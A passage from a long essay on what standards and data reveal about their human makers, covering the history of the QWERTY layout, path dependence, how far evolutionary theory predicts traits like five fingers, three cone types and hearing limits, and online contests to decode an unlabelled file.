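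Making new recordings is a cleaner solution. A microphone that responds well beyond human hearing, recorded at 192,000 24-bit measurements per second, would produce about six and a half times as much data as one channel of a compact disc. The extra range is itself useful for some technical work. A worn bearing often gives off ultrasound before anyone can hear a problem, and a system trained on MP3 recordings of machinery would miss this early sign.

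Speech is different because both the sound and the format reveal features of the human voice. Decoding a GSM call removes the list of lags stored in the format, but the vowels still repeat at the speaker's pitch and the resonances still depend on the length of the throat. Developers who wanted to hide the human voice from a system would have to leave recordings of people talking out of its training data. This would hardly affect a system that monitors bearings, but it would make it very hard to train one to design telephones.

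## Keyboard layouts

People type nearly all modern text on keyboards. Manufacturers space the keys to suit human hands, but the order of the letters comes mostly from the typewriters of the 1870s, even though almost nobody uses a typewriter now.

### Hands, wires and levers

On a full-sized keyboard, neighbouring keys are about 19 millimetres apart from centre to centre, roughly the width of an adult fingertip. Four fingers resting on adjacent keys span about 57 millimetres from the middle of the index finger to that of the little finger, which is comfortable for most adults. Three rows of letters and one of numbers keep every character within a few centimetres of those fingers. But people can manage other spacings too. The white keys of a piano are about 23.5 millimetres apart, and phone keys are only about 6 millimetres wide.

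Keyboards may have rows of keys as much because of a problem with wires as to keep the keys within reach. Yasuoka's *QWERTY Keyboards as Office Equipments* (2016) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, the Milwaukee inventor behind the QWERTY typewriter, first tried keys in a line like a piano's. Wires connected the keys to the typebars, the metal arms that print the characters, and the wires went slack as the keyboard got wider.

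The columns of keys slant for a purely mechanical reason. In a typewriter, each key has a lever running back into the machine, and the levers can pass one another only if no key is directly in front of another. The upper row of letters is therefore about a quarter of a key to the left of the middle row, and the bottom row is half a key to the right. Most computer keyboards keep this offset, although they have no levers.

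### How the letters got their places

The best-known explanation for the order of the letters is that Sholes wanted to stop the typebars from jamming. They hung in a circle and swung up to strike the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that if a typebar stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed that same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. In David's account, Sholes started with alphabetical order and rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming.

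A popular version of the story claims that he separated the most common pairs of letters. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, calculated how much work that would have taken. In a circle of 44 typebars, each has two neighbours among the other 43, so the chance that a given pair is adjacent is 2/43. A random arrangement would separate all twelve of the most common pairs with a probability of about

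(1 − 2/43)¹² ≈ 0.56.

So Sholes would have had little use for a list of common pairs. His harder problem was that he had only 18 numerals and punctuation marks to put between 26 letters, so some letters had to be neighbours. In Kay's reconstruction, these pairs hardly ever occur together in English, such as X and F. Someone typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would have struck neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times, compared with 5,599 times on an alphabetical keyboard.

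In *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, Yasuoka and Yasuoka (2011) argue that the layout developed to suit telegraph operators, who typed out Morse messages as they arrived. Sholes's first customer, in 1868, was the head of a telegraph college in Chicago. Sholes's machine had 28 keys in alphabetical order. Over the next few years, the letter I, also used as the numeral 1, moved close to the 8, making "1870" quicker to type. S moved between Z and E because the American Morse signal for Z was easy to confuse with S followed by E. In 1882 a new sales company moved M and swapped C with X to avoid infringing patents.

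Patents, typed letters and a magazine engraving of 1872 show many of these layouts, but the reasons for the changes are largely Yasuoka and Yasuoka's reconstruction. They also argue against the jamming theory, claiming that the typebars for E and R, a very common pair, were adjacent. But their own table puts the two 16 degrees apart. Neighbouring typebars in a circle of 44 are about 8 degrees apart, so there must have been another typebar between E and R, as Kay's theory predicts. Surviving machines provide a stronger objection, because the order of their typebars doesn't follow the keyboard exactly. Kay's count assumes a regular zigzag from keys to typebars, and since 146 is so low, even one misplaced letter could raise it considerably.

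A 1949 count, cited in a student paper (Kooperberg 2015), seems to contradict Kay. In it, QWERTY used close typebars 26 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a random layout. But "close" must have included more than immediate neighbours, which a random layout would use only about 5 per cent of the time. Sholes may have prevented the worst clashes without separating common letters any further.

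The inventors' papers don't settle the question. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 documents belonging to Sholes's partner James Densmore for *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) and found only a few minor references to the keyboard. They think the partners were protecting a trade secret, but people who considered the layout unimportant would also have written little about it. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* quotes a Smithsonian article that calls the jamming theory "not conclusive". Sholes later designed a different layout, but Kay argues in *QWERTY and the search for optimality* that Sholes's later work used the same principle of putting rare letter pairs together, which would make it more likely that he had used it deliberately in QWERTY.

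Both sides reject the claim that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. Telegraph operators had to keep up with the sender, and Sholes's letters show that he cared about speed.

### How early choices can last

QWERTY survived even though later typewriters had less need of a layout designed to prevent jams, and some had no typebars at all. It is the standard example of path dependence, in which a lasting outcome depends on early events that could have gone differently. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that choices made under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change.

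David illustrates this with a Pólya urn. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is as likely to be red as blue. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red it is 3/4, and after a third, 4/5.

After two draws there are three possible results:

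| Balls added | Probability | Share of red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Two red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3/4 |
| One of each | 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two blue | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/4 |

All three are equally likely. After any number of draws, every possible number of added red balls has the same probability. At the start, nobody can predict whether red will end up with a tenth of the urn or nine tenths.

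Red's share of each urn nevertheless stabilises, because a new ball changes it less as the total grows. One ball can change the share by up to a sixth when there are three balls, but by less than 0.1 of a percentage point when there are 1,000. The share also has no tendency to return to one half. With two red balls out of three, the average share after the next draw is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. If an urn has 750 red balls out of 1,000, there is about a 95 per cent chance that red's final share will be between 72 and 78 per cent.

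This simple urn usually keeps many balls of both colours, whereas QWERTY took almost the whole market. David therefore relies on a generalised version, studied by the economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues, in which a lead has a stronger effect. If the chance of adding a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, then with two red balls and one blue, the chance of red is 4/5 instead of 2/3, and with three red and one blue it is 9/10. One colour's share eventually approaches 100 per cent, but at the start either could win.

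In David's account, each choice of QWERTY by a typist or employer made the next more likely, because typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining a typist was expensive, but manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. QWERTY's early lead was small, with about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

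The actual market was less random than draws from an urn. Yasuoka and Yasuoka report that five leading manufacturers combined in 1893 and all adopted QWERTY, which was the de facto standard by 1898. That was more like one large addition to the urn than a long series of separate draws.

### Whether QWERTY is a bad layout

David goes further and argues that the industry standardised on the wrong system. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *The Fable of the Keys* that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak.

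The Navy evidence is weak. According to Galbraith and Kay, Dvorak himself conducted the 1944 study, wrote the report and stood to earn licence fees from his patent. A government study of 20 typists in 1956 found Dvorak users less accurate and recommended against switching. But Kay (2011) points out that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster. In a competitive market, even small advantages like these should help a product unless something prevents it.

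*How Bad Is QWERTY, Really*, a review by a programmer who uses another layout, concludes with 80 per cent confidence that QWERTY is somewhat slower, but that few people type enough for switching to make them much more productive. It also warns that economists often wrote about keyboards to argue about whether markets work. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of people getting stuck with an inferior product, but choosing a product in a laboratory doesn't require unlearning years of habit.

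In 2013 Kay argued that if history were replayed, QWERTY would always win. Galbraith and Kay support this by showing that Dvorak's layout would have caused 2,358 successive strikes of neighbouring typebars in Twain's book, about 16 times as many as QWERTY. Yet they concede that exchanging V and J might have prevented jams just as well. A replay could therefore have produced a slightly different keyboard, or a very different one if rival machines without typebars had succeeded first.

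QWERTY's letter order could preserve evidence of an obsolete machine even if no other layout were better, so someone trying to learn about its makers doesn't need to know whether it is inefficient. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which argues against lock-in, accepts that the past influences the future. French and German typists have the same kind of hands but use different layouts, AZERTY and QWERTZ, so anatomy doesn't determine the letter order.

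### What a layout table reveals

The Linux operating system numbers the keys from Q to P as 16 to 25, those from A to L as 30 to 38, and those from Z to M as 44 to 50. A reader with its source code could guess that the keys form rows of ten, nine and seven. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to assign 26 letters to these places, so specifying one takes about 88 bits, hardly any of which carry information about human hands.

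The middle row of a QWERTY keyboard contains D, F, G, H, J, K and L in alphabetical order. Seven letters arranged at random would fall in that order only once in 5,040 times, so a reader who knew the alphabet could reasonably infer that QWERTY began as an alphabetical keyboard.

Other patterns are less reliable. All the letters of "typewriter" are in the upper row, which David thought helped salesmen type the name quickly. Kay put the chance of this happening at random at about 1 in 5,000. If E, Y, U, I and O were already in that row, however, five places remained for 21 letters, and the chance that T, P, W and R all got one was

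(5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (21 × 20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 1/1,200.

A reader who tests thousands of dictionary words should expect some coincidences. Kay first thought the arrangement was probably deliberate, but he and Galbraith now consider David's explanation unlikely.

A layout designed for the hand would reveal more about human hands than QWERTY does. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak put the letters for about 70 per cent of keystrokes in the middle row, where the fingers rest, and gave the right hand more work because most people are right-handed. A reader who assumed that QWERTY followed the same rules would wrongly conclude that people rest their fingers on the upper row, because E, T, O and I are there.

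Neither layout is enough to determine how many fingers its users have. Yasuoka and Yasuoka describe a six-finger method taught in 1878 and an eight-finger method from 1882, both for early versions of QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay mention an 1887 editorial that recommended using only two fingers of each hand. They also cite a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers in which few people, even trained typists, used all ten fingers.

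### Reading typing errors

A reader without a layout table could use typing errors to work out which keys are adjacent. People often hit a key next to the one they want, so "sand" becomes "sabd" more often than "sapd". The reader could count how often each letter replaces another, then build a map by placing frequently confused letters close together.

The map might also show the slant of the key columns. With keys 19 millimetres apart in each direction, S is 19 millimetres from A and D, about 20 from W, 21 from Z and X, and 24 from E. The next nearest letter, Q, is 30 millimetres away. If the columns were straight, S would have four neighbours at 19 millimetres and four at 27. Enough typing errors could distinguish these patterns and reveal the slant, which was caused by typewriter levers that disappeared decades ago.

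A rough calculation gives the minimum number of errors needed. On a QWERTY keyboard, 55 of the 325 possible pairs of letters are neighbours. Suppose that all letters are equally common, that half of all substitutions involve neighbours, and that the rest are spread evenly over the other pairs. Each error then supplies on average

0.5 log₂(0.5 / (55/325)) + 0.5 log₂(0.5 / (270/325)) ≈ 0.42 bits

about the layout. To obtain 88 bits, a reader would need at least 210 errors. Real text would require many more, because some letters are rare and not every mistake comes from a finger. People may confuse M and N because they sound alike, and I and O because both are vowels. On a QWERTY keyboard both pairs are also neighbours.

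Even a perfect map would leave the size of the hand unknown. Fingers that typically miss by 5 millimetres on keys 19 millimetres apart would make the same errors as fingers that miss by 10 on keys 38 apart. The number of fingers would also be uncertain, because the same wrong letter can come from one finger hitting the wrong key or a neighbouring finger moving by mistake. If everyone used the eight-finger method, errors might cluster among letters that share a finger, such as W, S and X, but a corpus mixes the habits of many typists.

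Galbraith and Kay cite research showing that people type a pair of letters faster with two hands than with one. A reader with keystroke timings might therefore divide the letters into two groups and infer that typists have two hands, but ordinary text doesn't record these timings.

Password lists reveal the keyboard layout quickly. People often choose "qwerty", "asdfgh" and "zxcvbn", which run along the rows, or "qazwsx", which runs down two columns. A reader could recover most of the keyboard without errors by joining overlapping strings, but couldn't distinguish the layout from its mirror image. Computer games could settle that, because many use W, A, S and D to move up, left, down and right on the screen.

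### Cleaning the text

A spelling corrector could remove most typing errors with little computation, but it would also damage technical text. Ethanal and ethanol are different substances, and a corrector that treated the rarer word as a mistake would name the wrong one. In source code, correcting an oddly spelled name in only one place can stop a program from working. A system trained only on perfect text might also handle an engineer's mistyped question badly.

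Developers could delete familiar strings such as "qwerty" and leave out password lists, keyboard drivers and games. A system meant to design bridges or catalysts would lose little, but one meant to write software would lose useful examples.

Other signs of the keyboard would survive. Most keyboards have no key for ≠, μ or ², so programmers write "!=" and scientists write "um" for micrometres and "x^2" for a square. Developers could replace these with the symbols in prose, but in code they would also have to change the programming languages. A system trained on the altered code would write programs that existing compilers reject, unless another program translated the symbols back.

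## Which of these traits evolutionary theory could predict

Evolutionary theory could not have predicted the order of the letters on a QWERTY keyboard, which a few inventors chose in the 1870s. At most, a theorist could predict that makers with fingers would space the keys to fit them. It is harder to say what a theorist could predict about the human body from physics and natural selection, without ever having observed life on Earth.

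### Two meanings of contingency

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and expected a radically different result. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty separates two claims in Gould's argument. The first, unpredictability, is that two identical populations in identical environments can evolve differently because mutations arise at random and in a random order. The second, causal dependence, is that what a lineage becomes depends on what it was before, because natural selection can work only with the variations that its ancestors' bodies allow.

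Beatty contrasts causal dependence with a marble in a bowl. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever inside the rim it started, so its final position carries no trace of its past. Whales, like fish, have no legs, which suits a swimming animal. But unlike the marble, they still carry a trace of their past, the remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

A theorist could predict a trait that evolves regardless of earlier events without knowing any history. To predict a trait that depends on earlier events, the theorist would also need to know the ancestor, and even that wouldn't be sufficient if chance mutations matter enough.

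Real cases fall between these extremes. Beatty discusses a study of anole lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged type that lives on twigs and a longer-legged type that lives on tree trunks and the ground. Selection produced similar bodies several times, although it started with anoles each time.

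In a later blog post with the same title, Beatty describes an experiment that comes closer to Gould's replay. Richard Lenski and colleagues kept twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical conditions, with food that included citrate, which the bacteria couldn't use. After 30,000 generations none of the populations could use it, but by generation 31,500 one could. The researchers then thawed frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again, and the ability appeared repeatedly. Nobody could have said at the start which population would evolve it, but the outcome became much easier to predict once earlier mutations had made it more likely. The accuracy of a theorist's forecast may therefore depend on the point in history at which it begins.

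### Five fingers

A theorist could expect toolmakers to have a hand of some kind, with at least two parts that close on each other. If their bodies were symmetrical, both hands would probably have the same number of fingers. It is much harder to find a reason for that number to be five.

The fossil record suggests that there wasn't a strong one. *Acanthostega*, one of the earliest known animals with limbs, lived about 360 million years ago. The Tree of Life Web Project gives it eight digits on each limb, while the University of Maryland's *Acanthostega gunnari* gives it eight fingers and seven toes. *The emergence of early tetrapods* recounts how the discovery of its eight-fingered forelimb prompted researchers to clean a hind limb of its relative *Ichthyostega*. They found seven toes in a pattern unlike any other, and Coates and Clack published the result in 1990.

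According to Coates, in *Fins to Limbs*, five digits evolved only once, before the ancestors of modern amphibians separated from those of reptiles, birds and mammals. The five fingers of a human and the five toes of a lizard therefore count as one case, as decimal numerals in two related languages may. *Acanthostega* probably used its limbs as paddles, so the number of digits that suited it might not have suited an animal that walked. But knowing this would still give a theorist no obvious reason to predict five digits rather than four or six.

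Selection has changed the number of digits since then, usually by reducing it. Horses stand on one toe per foot and cattle on two. Giant pandas grip bamboo with the help of an enlarged wrist bone that looks like a sixth finger. This fits causal dependence, since selection modified a bone that the panda's ancestors already had.

### Three types of cone

A theorist could work out that colour vision needs at least two types of receptor to compare. Each additional type should help less than the one before, because the light from natural surfaces varies fairly smoothly with wavelength. That favours a small number of types but doesn't single out three. Most birds have four types of cone for colour, most mammals have two, and Old World monkeys, apes and humans have three.

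*Color vision diversity and significance in primates* (Kawamura, 2016) traces these differences to an early vertebrate ancestor with genes for four cone pigments, the light-absorbing molecules that determine which wavelengths a cone detects. Birds kept all four, but early mammals lost some, apparently because they were active in dim light. The review *Horse vision through two lenses* suggests that they were active then to avoid predators that hunted by day, and that they may have kept two pigments rather than fewer because they were active around dawn and dusk, when there is still some light.

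Both main branches of living mammals kept two pigments, including the one for long wavelengths. But *Diversified Mammalian Visual Adaptations to Bright- or Dim-Light Environments* reports that the platypus and its relatives kept a different short-wavelength pigment from the one other mammals kept. Dim light might explain why both branches ended up with two pigments, but it doesn't obviously explain why their short-wavelength pigments differ.

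Humans have a third cone type because the gene for the long-wavelength pigment was accidentally duplicated on the X chromosome of an Old World primate about 30 million years ago. The two copies then diverged, and changes at only three positions in the protein account for most of the difference, shifting the most strongly absorbed wavelength from about 560 nanometres to about 530. The peaks of the M and L cones are therefore close together, while the S cone's peak is more than 100 nanometres away. An engineer choosing three sensors to cover the spectrum would probably have spaced them more evenly.

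Kawamura points out that the duplication was useful because of two features primates already had. First, nerve cells in the retina compared one cone, or a few, with their neighbours. These cells had evolved for sharp vision, but could also compare the new cone types. Second, the gene was on the X chromosome. Only one of the two X chromosomes is active in each cell of a female mammal, so a female with two versions of the gene automatically has them active in different cones.

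Most New World monkeys have a single long-wavelength gene that comes in several versions. All males therefore have two cone types, while females have two or three, depending on whether they inherited different versions. Of the 16 genera that Kawamura describes, 14 have this mixed system. Howler monkeys independently acquired a duplicate gene, which gave both sexes three cone types, while the nocturnal owl monkeys kept only one. Because these monkeys share an ancestor, comparing them is similar to rerunning evolution from the same starting point, although the genera haven't lived in identical conditions. A theorist who knew the ancestor could have listed the likely outcomes but would have struggled to predict which lineages would reach each one.

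Why the third cone type spread is less clear. The usual hypothesis is that it helped primates find reddish fruit among green leaves. Monkeys with three cone types have done better in captive studies, but evidence from the wild was scarce for years. *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates* found no advantage among spider monkeys feeding at close range, where differences in brightness helped monkeys with two and three cone types equally. *Trichromacy increases fruit intake rates of wild capuchins* (2017) found that capuchins with three cone types ate fruit faster. The third cone type may also have helped primates find flowers. *Trichromatic perception of flower colour improves resource detection among New World monkeys* (Hogan, Fedigan and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the flowers capuchins eat stand out better to those with three cone types.

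*Palm fruit colours are linked to the broad-scale distribution and diversification of primate colour vision systems* compared more than 400 primate species with more than 1,700 palm species. In Africa, places where more of the palms had conspicuous fruit also had more primate species with three cone types. There was no such link in Asia or the Americas. The African primates and palms began diversifying together about 10 million years ago, some 20 million years after the gene duplication, so their shared diversification can't explain how three-cone vision began.

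Even if fruit was the reason a third cone type evolved, a theorist would have needed to know that the makers of digital images descended from sharp-eyed fruit-eaters with a suitable gene on the X chromosome. Kawamura notes that other day-active mammals with similar diets never evolved a third cone type, perhaps because their vision wasn't sharp enough to benefit.

### The highest audible pitch

The upper limit of human hearing, which the compact disc's sampling rate had to accommodate, is easier to predict. Heffner and Heffner (2016), in *The Evolution of Mammalian Sound Localization*, argue that this limit follows largely from the size of our heads.

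Animals locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear and how loud it is there. In a small head the time difference is tiny, so loudness matters more. But low-pitched sounds bend around a small head and reach both ears almost equally loud, so a small mammal has to hear higher frequencies, which its head can block. High frequencies also interact with the folds of the outer ear, which helps an animal tell whether a sound comes from in front, behind, above or below.

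The Heffners measure head size by the time sound takes to travel around the head from one ear to the other. Across 69 species, this measure has a correlation of −0.79 with the highest frequency an animal can hear at 60 decibels, so it accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in that limit. Healthy young people can hear up to 17,600 hertz at that level, which doesn't differ significantly from the prediction for a mammal with a head our size. The Indian elephant's limit is 10,500 hertz, while more than half of the mammals tested can hear above 50,000.

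Bruce Masterton and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1969 with data on 18 species, and the correlation has since held across nearly four times as many. But the explanation has needed amendments. Horses, pigs and cattle can't use differences in loudness to locate high tones, though they still hear high frequencies. *High-Frequency Hearing* (Heffner and Heffner, 2008) concludes that these animals need high frequencies to use cues from the outer ear. Echolocating bats hear about half an octave higher than their head size predicts. Some burrowing rodents hear high pitches much less well than the theory predicts, but they have also lost the ability to locate brief sounds, which supports the theory more than it weakens it.

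Other selection pressures may contribute. *Coevolution of vocal signal characteristics and hearing sensitivity in forest mammals* examines the role of calls in 51 species, controlling for head size. The Heffners think high-pitched calls mostly took advantage of hearing that had evolved to locate sounds.

A theorist without data on mammals would do less well. An object casts a clear sound shadow when the wavelength is no longer than the object is wide. For a head 17 centimetres across, with sound travelling at 340 metres per second, that happens above

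340 / 0.17 = 2,000 hertz.

The human limit is nearly nine times as high. Physics explains why animals with smaller heads need to hear higher frequencies, but the Heffners' prediction for humans comes from a line fitted to mammals on Earth.

The theorist would also have to know that the makers were mammals. Many birds have heads as small as a mouse's, but birds hear little above 10,000 hertz. *Petrosal morphology and cochlear function in Mesozoic stem therians* infers from fossils that even some early relatives of modern mammals had a cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates pitches, that was too short for the methods mammals now use to locate sounds.

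### Deriving the ear's filters from sound

Evolutionary theory has a better chance of predicting the ear's filters than its upper limit. According to the efficient-coding hypothesis, senses evolved to represent natural signals with as little redundancy as possible. If so, a theorist with the right signals could calculate the best code for them and expect animals to use something similar.

In *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, Lewicki (2002) applied this idea to hearing. He looked for filters whose outputs were as independent of one another as possible. The filters that suited human speech matched the tuning of nerve fibres in a cat's ear.

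Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, improved the model by treating a sound as a series of brief events:

x(t) = Σ sᵢ φᵢ(t − τᵢ) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the sound wave, sᵢ is the strength of event i, τᵢ is its time, and ε(t) is the part of the wave that the events don't capture. The shape φᵢ comes from a set of 30 shapes that the program can reuse any number of times.

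All 30 shapes began as random noise. The program searched each recorded sentence for the place where one of the shapes fitted best, subtracted that shape at the right strength, and repeated the search on the remainder until only weak events were left. Then it adjusted the shapes it had used so that the remainder would be smaller. The program could also lengthen or shorten the shapes, but the procedure included no information about the ear.

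After training, each shape was a wave that started abruptly and died away gradually. Smith and Lewicki paired each shape with the most similar filter that other researchers had measured in the cat's auditory nerve. The correlation was above 0.8 for 25 of the 30 shapes and above 0.5 for the rest. Choosing the most similar filter makes the match look somewhat better, but the whole set of shapes also reproduced the way the nerve filters' widths increase with frequency, including changes in the trend at both ends of the range. MP3's table of band boundaries follows broadly the same pattern.

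Smith and Lewicki published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2006. The accompanying commentary, *Neurobiology: Efficiency measures* (2006), describes the aim as finding the sparsest code, the one that requires the least activity.

These results support a strong argument that many traits that seem contingent are predictable. A struck branch or a falling stone makes a sound that begins suddenly and then fades as friction uses up the energy. The same would happen on any planet with solid objects and an atmosphere, so ears there might have similar filters. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) found that, in a wide variety of natural images and sounds, when one filter responds strongly, the responses of others vary more widely, even if the filters don't overlap. An efficient sense would compensate by reducing each filter's response when its neighbours were active, which resembles masking in both sight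 and hearing.

Li and colleagues obtained contrast sensitivity from autoencoders, which fits the same argument. If that argument is right, a theorist could derive much of what MP3 and JPEG show about people without examining anyone. The formats would then be mainly evidence of their makers' surroundings, which inhabitants of a similar planet would share.

### What the derivations take from Earth

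However, these calculations start with data from Earth, including sounds made by its animals. Lewicki found that the best code depended on the kind of sound. For animal calls, it resembled a Fourier transform, whose filters all have the same width in hertz. For sounds such as rustling leaves and breaking twigs, it resembled a wavelet transform, whose filters widen in proportion to pitch. Only a combination of the two kinds of sound gave filters that widened with pitch as the ear's do. A theorist who had never observed life on Earth would have no animal calls to include and would not know how much weight to give them.

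Speech is an even stranger starting point for predicting an ear. Cats don't talk, so their hearing can't have evolved to suit English. More likely, speech developed to suit ears that mammals already had. In that case, deriving the ear from speech partly recovers what the ear contributed to speech. *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system* (Stilp and Assgari, 2015) extended the comparison beyond the American English used in earlier derivations. A match in many languages makes it less likely that English is a special case, but it could still result from speech adapting to the ear, since all languages come from speakers with human ears.

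Recording formats also affect these predictions. Smith and Lewicki's sentences came from a standard collection recorded at 16,000 measurements per second, so they contained nothing above 8,000 hertz. Their program therefore couldn't have shown whether the best ear for English would respond at 12,000 hertz.

Timing matters as much as data, because most of these derivations came after researchers knew the answer. Lewicki could compare his filters with measurements that already existed. A modeller in that position can try different sounds, noise levels and definitions of efficiency until something fits. Suppose a wrong model has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the ear by luck. A match on the only attempt would supply 4 bits of evidence for a theory that guaranteed one. If the modeller makes eight independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of at least one lucky match is

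1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 0.40,

and the evidence falls to about 1.3 bits. Nobody has shown that Smith and Lewicki searched in this way, and their detailed match across 30 filters would be hard to get by luck. But readers of the published result can't easily tell how many choices came before it.

Theorists can also adjust the body size they assume after they know the result. For pure tones, people can compare the timing at their two ears only at low frequencies. One evolutionary explanation is that this limit keeps the brain from matching a wave at one ear with the wrong wave at the other, which could happen at higher frequencies. Hartmann and Macaulay (2014), in *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences*, calculated that this explanation works only if the limit evolved or developed for heads half the size of a modern adult's. Supporters can appeal to small-headed ancestors or to childhood,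 and they may be right, but a theorist who started from the adult head would have predicted the wrong limit.

Efficient coding is therefore better at predicting the general form of a sense than its details. Given a suitable set of sounds, it can suggest how the ear's filters should widen as pitch rises, but it can't predict the limits of hearing or how many fingers we have.

### Predicting a trait and identifying it

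How well theory predicts a trait and how well a standard identifies it are separate questions.

| Class | Trait | What theory offers | What the standard offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A smallest visible detail | Every eye of finite size has one | A size, if the reader knows the viewing distance |
| Predictable | At least two ears | Comparing two places helps locate a sound | Two channels, which might only mean two loudspeakers |
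| Narrowed by theory | Upper limit of hearing | A rough figure for a mammal with a known head size | A likely range of 16,000 to 22,050 hertz |
| Narrowed by theory | Widths of the ear's filters | The general pattern, given suitable sounds | Approximate widths in MP3's band table |
| Narrowed by theory | Number of cone types | More than one, but probably few | Three channels, which are modest evidence of three types |
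| Recoverable only from a record | Five fingers on each hand | Several fingers | Base ten, which would suit ten of anything |
| Recoverable only from a record | M and L cones with peaks 30 nanometres apart | No reason to expect it | A family of possible cone curves |
| Recoverable only from a record | Letter order | Nothing | The exact order, in a layout table |

Traits that evolutionary theory can't predict have to be learned from a record, such as a standard, a fossil or a gene. Letter order is the easiest of these to learn from a standard, because a layout table lists it. The number of fingers is just as hard to predict, and the use of base ten may not settle it.

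Suppose theory makes every number from three to eight fingers per hand equally likely, and makers with ten fingers again have a 73 per cent chance of choosing base ten. The odds of five fingers per hand are then 1 to 5. If makers with any other number of fingers would choose base ten 1 per cent of the time, seeing base ten raises those odds to 73 to 5, a probability of about 94 per cent. If they would choose it 30 per cent of the time, the probability is about 33 per cent. The theorist starts out knowing equally little about the hand in both cases, so the difference comes from how closely the number base depends on the hand.

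Colour-matching tables contain precise measurements that depend on the gap between the M and L cones' spectral sensitivities, but a reader could work out the gap only with extra evidence, such as colour-blind people's matches or the pigments' absorption spectra from a biochemistry paper.

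## Tests of reading data without a key

People who disagree about how much can be learned from sparse data have tried to settle the question with puzzles. One person publishes an unlabelled file, often with a story about aliens, and others try to work out what produced it. The results show how well people can find structure in unfamiliar data, but most of those who tried already had a lot in common with the puzzle-maker.

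### A file of 2,095 numbers

The 2022 online contest, whose decimal constants pointed to base ten, grew out of the argument over Yudkowsky's story. The organiser asked entrants to imagine that a friend at NASA had sent them a file that might come from aliens. Entrants could work together and had two weeks to find a short program that would generate the file, but they found one in two days.

The program starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and adds numbers to the end. At each step it checks the next two unread numbers, a and b. If both are between −2 and 2, it reads them and adds three numbers, ab + 1, a − b and b − a. Otherwise it reads only a and adds a/2. At the first step 2.1 is too large, so the program adds half of 1.3, which is 0.65. At the second it adds half of 2.1, which is 1.05. At the third it reads −0.5 and 0.65 and adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. After 1,000 steps the list has 2,095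 numbers.

Entrants soon noticed a pattern in the file that repeated every 64 bits. In each 64-bit chunk, the last six bits matched one another and the bit before them was the opposite. One entrant wondered whether the aliens had added spare bits to mark the end of each chunk. The pattern came from IEEE 754, which adds 1,023 to a floating-point number's exponent before storing it. The number 1.3 has an exponent of 0, stored as 01111111111, while 2.1 has an exponent of 1, stored as 10000000000. The stored exponent of any number between about 0.00003 and 131,000 in size starts with one bit followed by six of the opposite value.

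Another entrant recognised the format, and the first few chunks decoded to short decimals. People then looked for relations between the numbers, such as one being half of another or two differing only in sign, until someone found the whole rule.

A reader who had never seen the format might still have worked it out. If the reader knew that each chunk held a sign, an exponent and a significand, there would be only 62 ways to divide the 63 bits left after the sign, and the right one makes the early numbers simple. But the reader would also have to guess the exponent's offset of 1,023, the order of the bytes and the leading 1 that the format leaves out. It is hard to say how long this would take someone who had never thought of storing numbers that way.

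One entrant started a list of the group's many "unfair advantages". The entrants could guess that a person had written the file on an ordinary computer, and the rules implied that a short program existed. Their computers also rounded numbers in the same way as the organiser's, so they could check the answer bit for bit.

Shared background also produced false leads. One person pointed out that 13 and 21, from the seeds 13/10 and 21/10, are Fibonacci numbers. Another found that related chunks lay at positions whose ratio was close to 2/e, or 0.736, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The ratio arose because the program had read 1,546 numbers by the time it had written 2,095, which gives 0.738, and the program's rule does not involve e.

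The organiser counted the quick solution in favour of intelligence but regretted using a standard format. The story about aliens had led many entrants to reject the correct explanation despite the evidence for it. For future contests, the organiser recommended stranger encodings, a trickier program and a message that, like measurements of a larger system, left out some of the data. A participant in the original argument was disappointed because their claim that unknown files are hard to read had excluded such easy encodings.

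The contest partly supports the optimists. People found an exact rule of fewer than 20 lines for a file that an ordinary zip program could only shrink to 59 per cent of its size. But the numbers in the file didn't describe anything, so nobody had to work out what they meant or what their maker was like.

### Disguised files

A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its program was about as short as the first puzzle's but took nearly ten minutes to run, and it used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists. Its author said it would be a shock if anyone solved it. No solution appears in the discussion, so the puzzle may well have remained unsolved. That is only weak evidence against the optimists, because one commenter thought many people had used up their effort and interest on the first contest.

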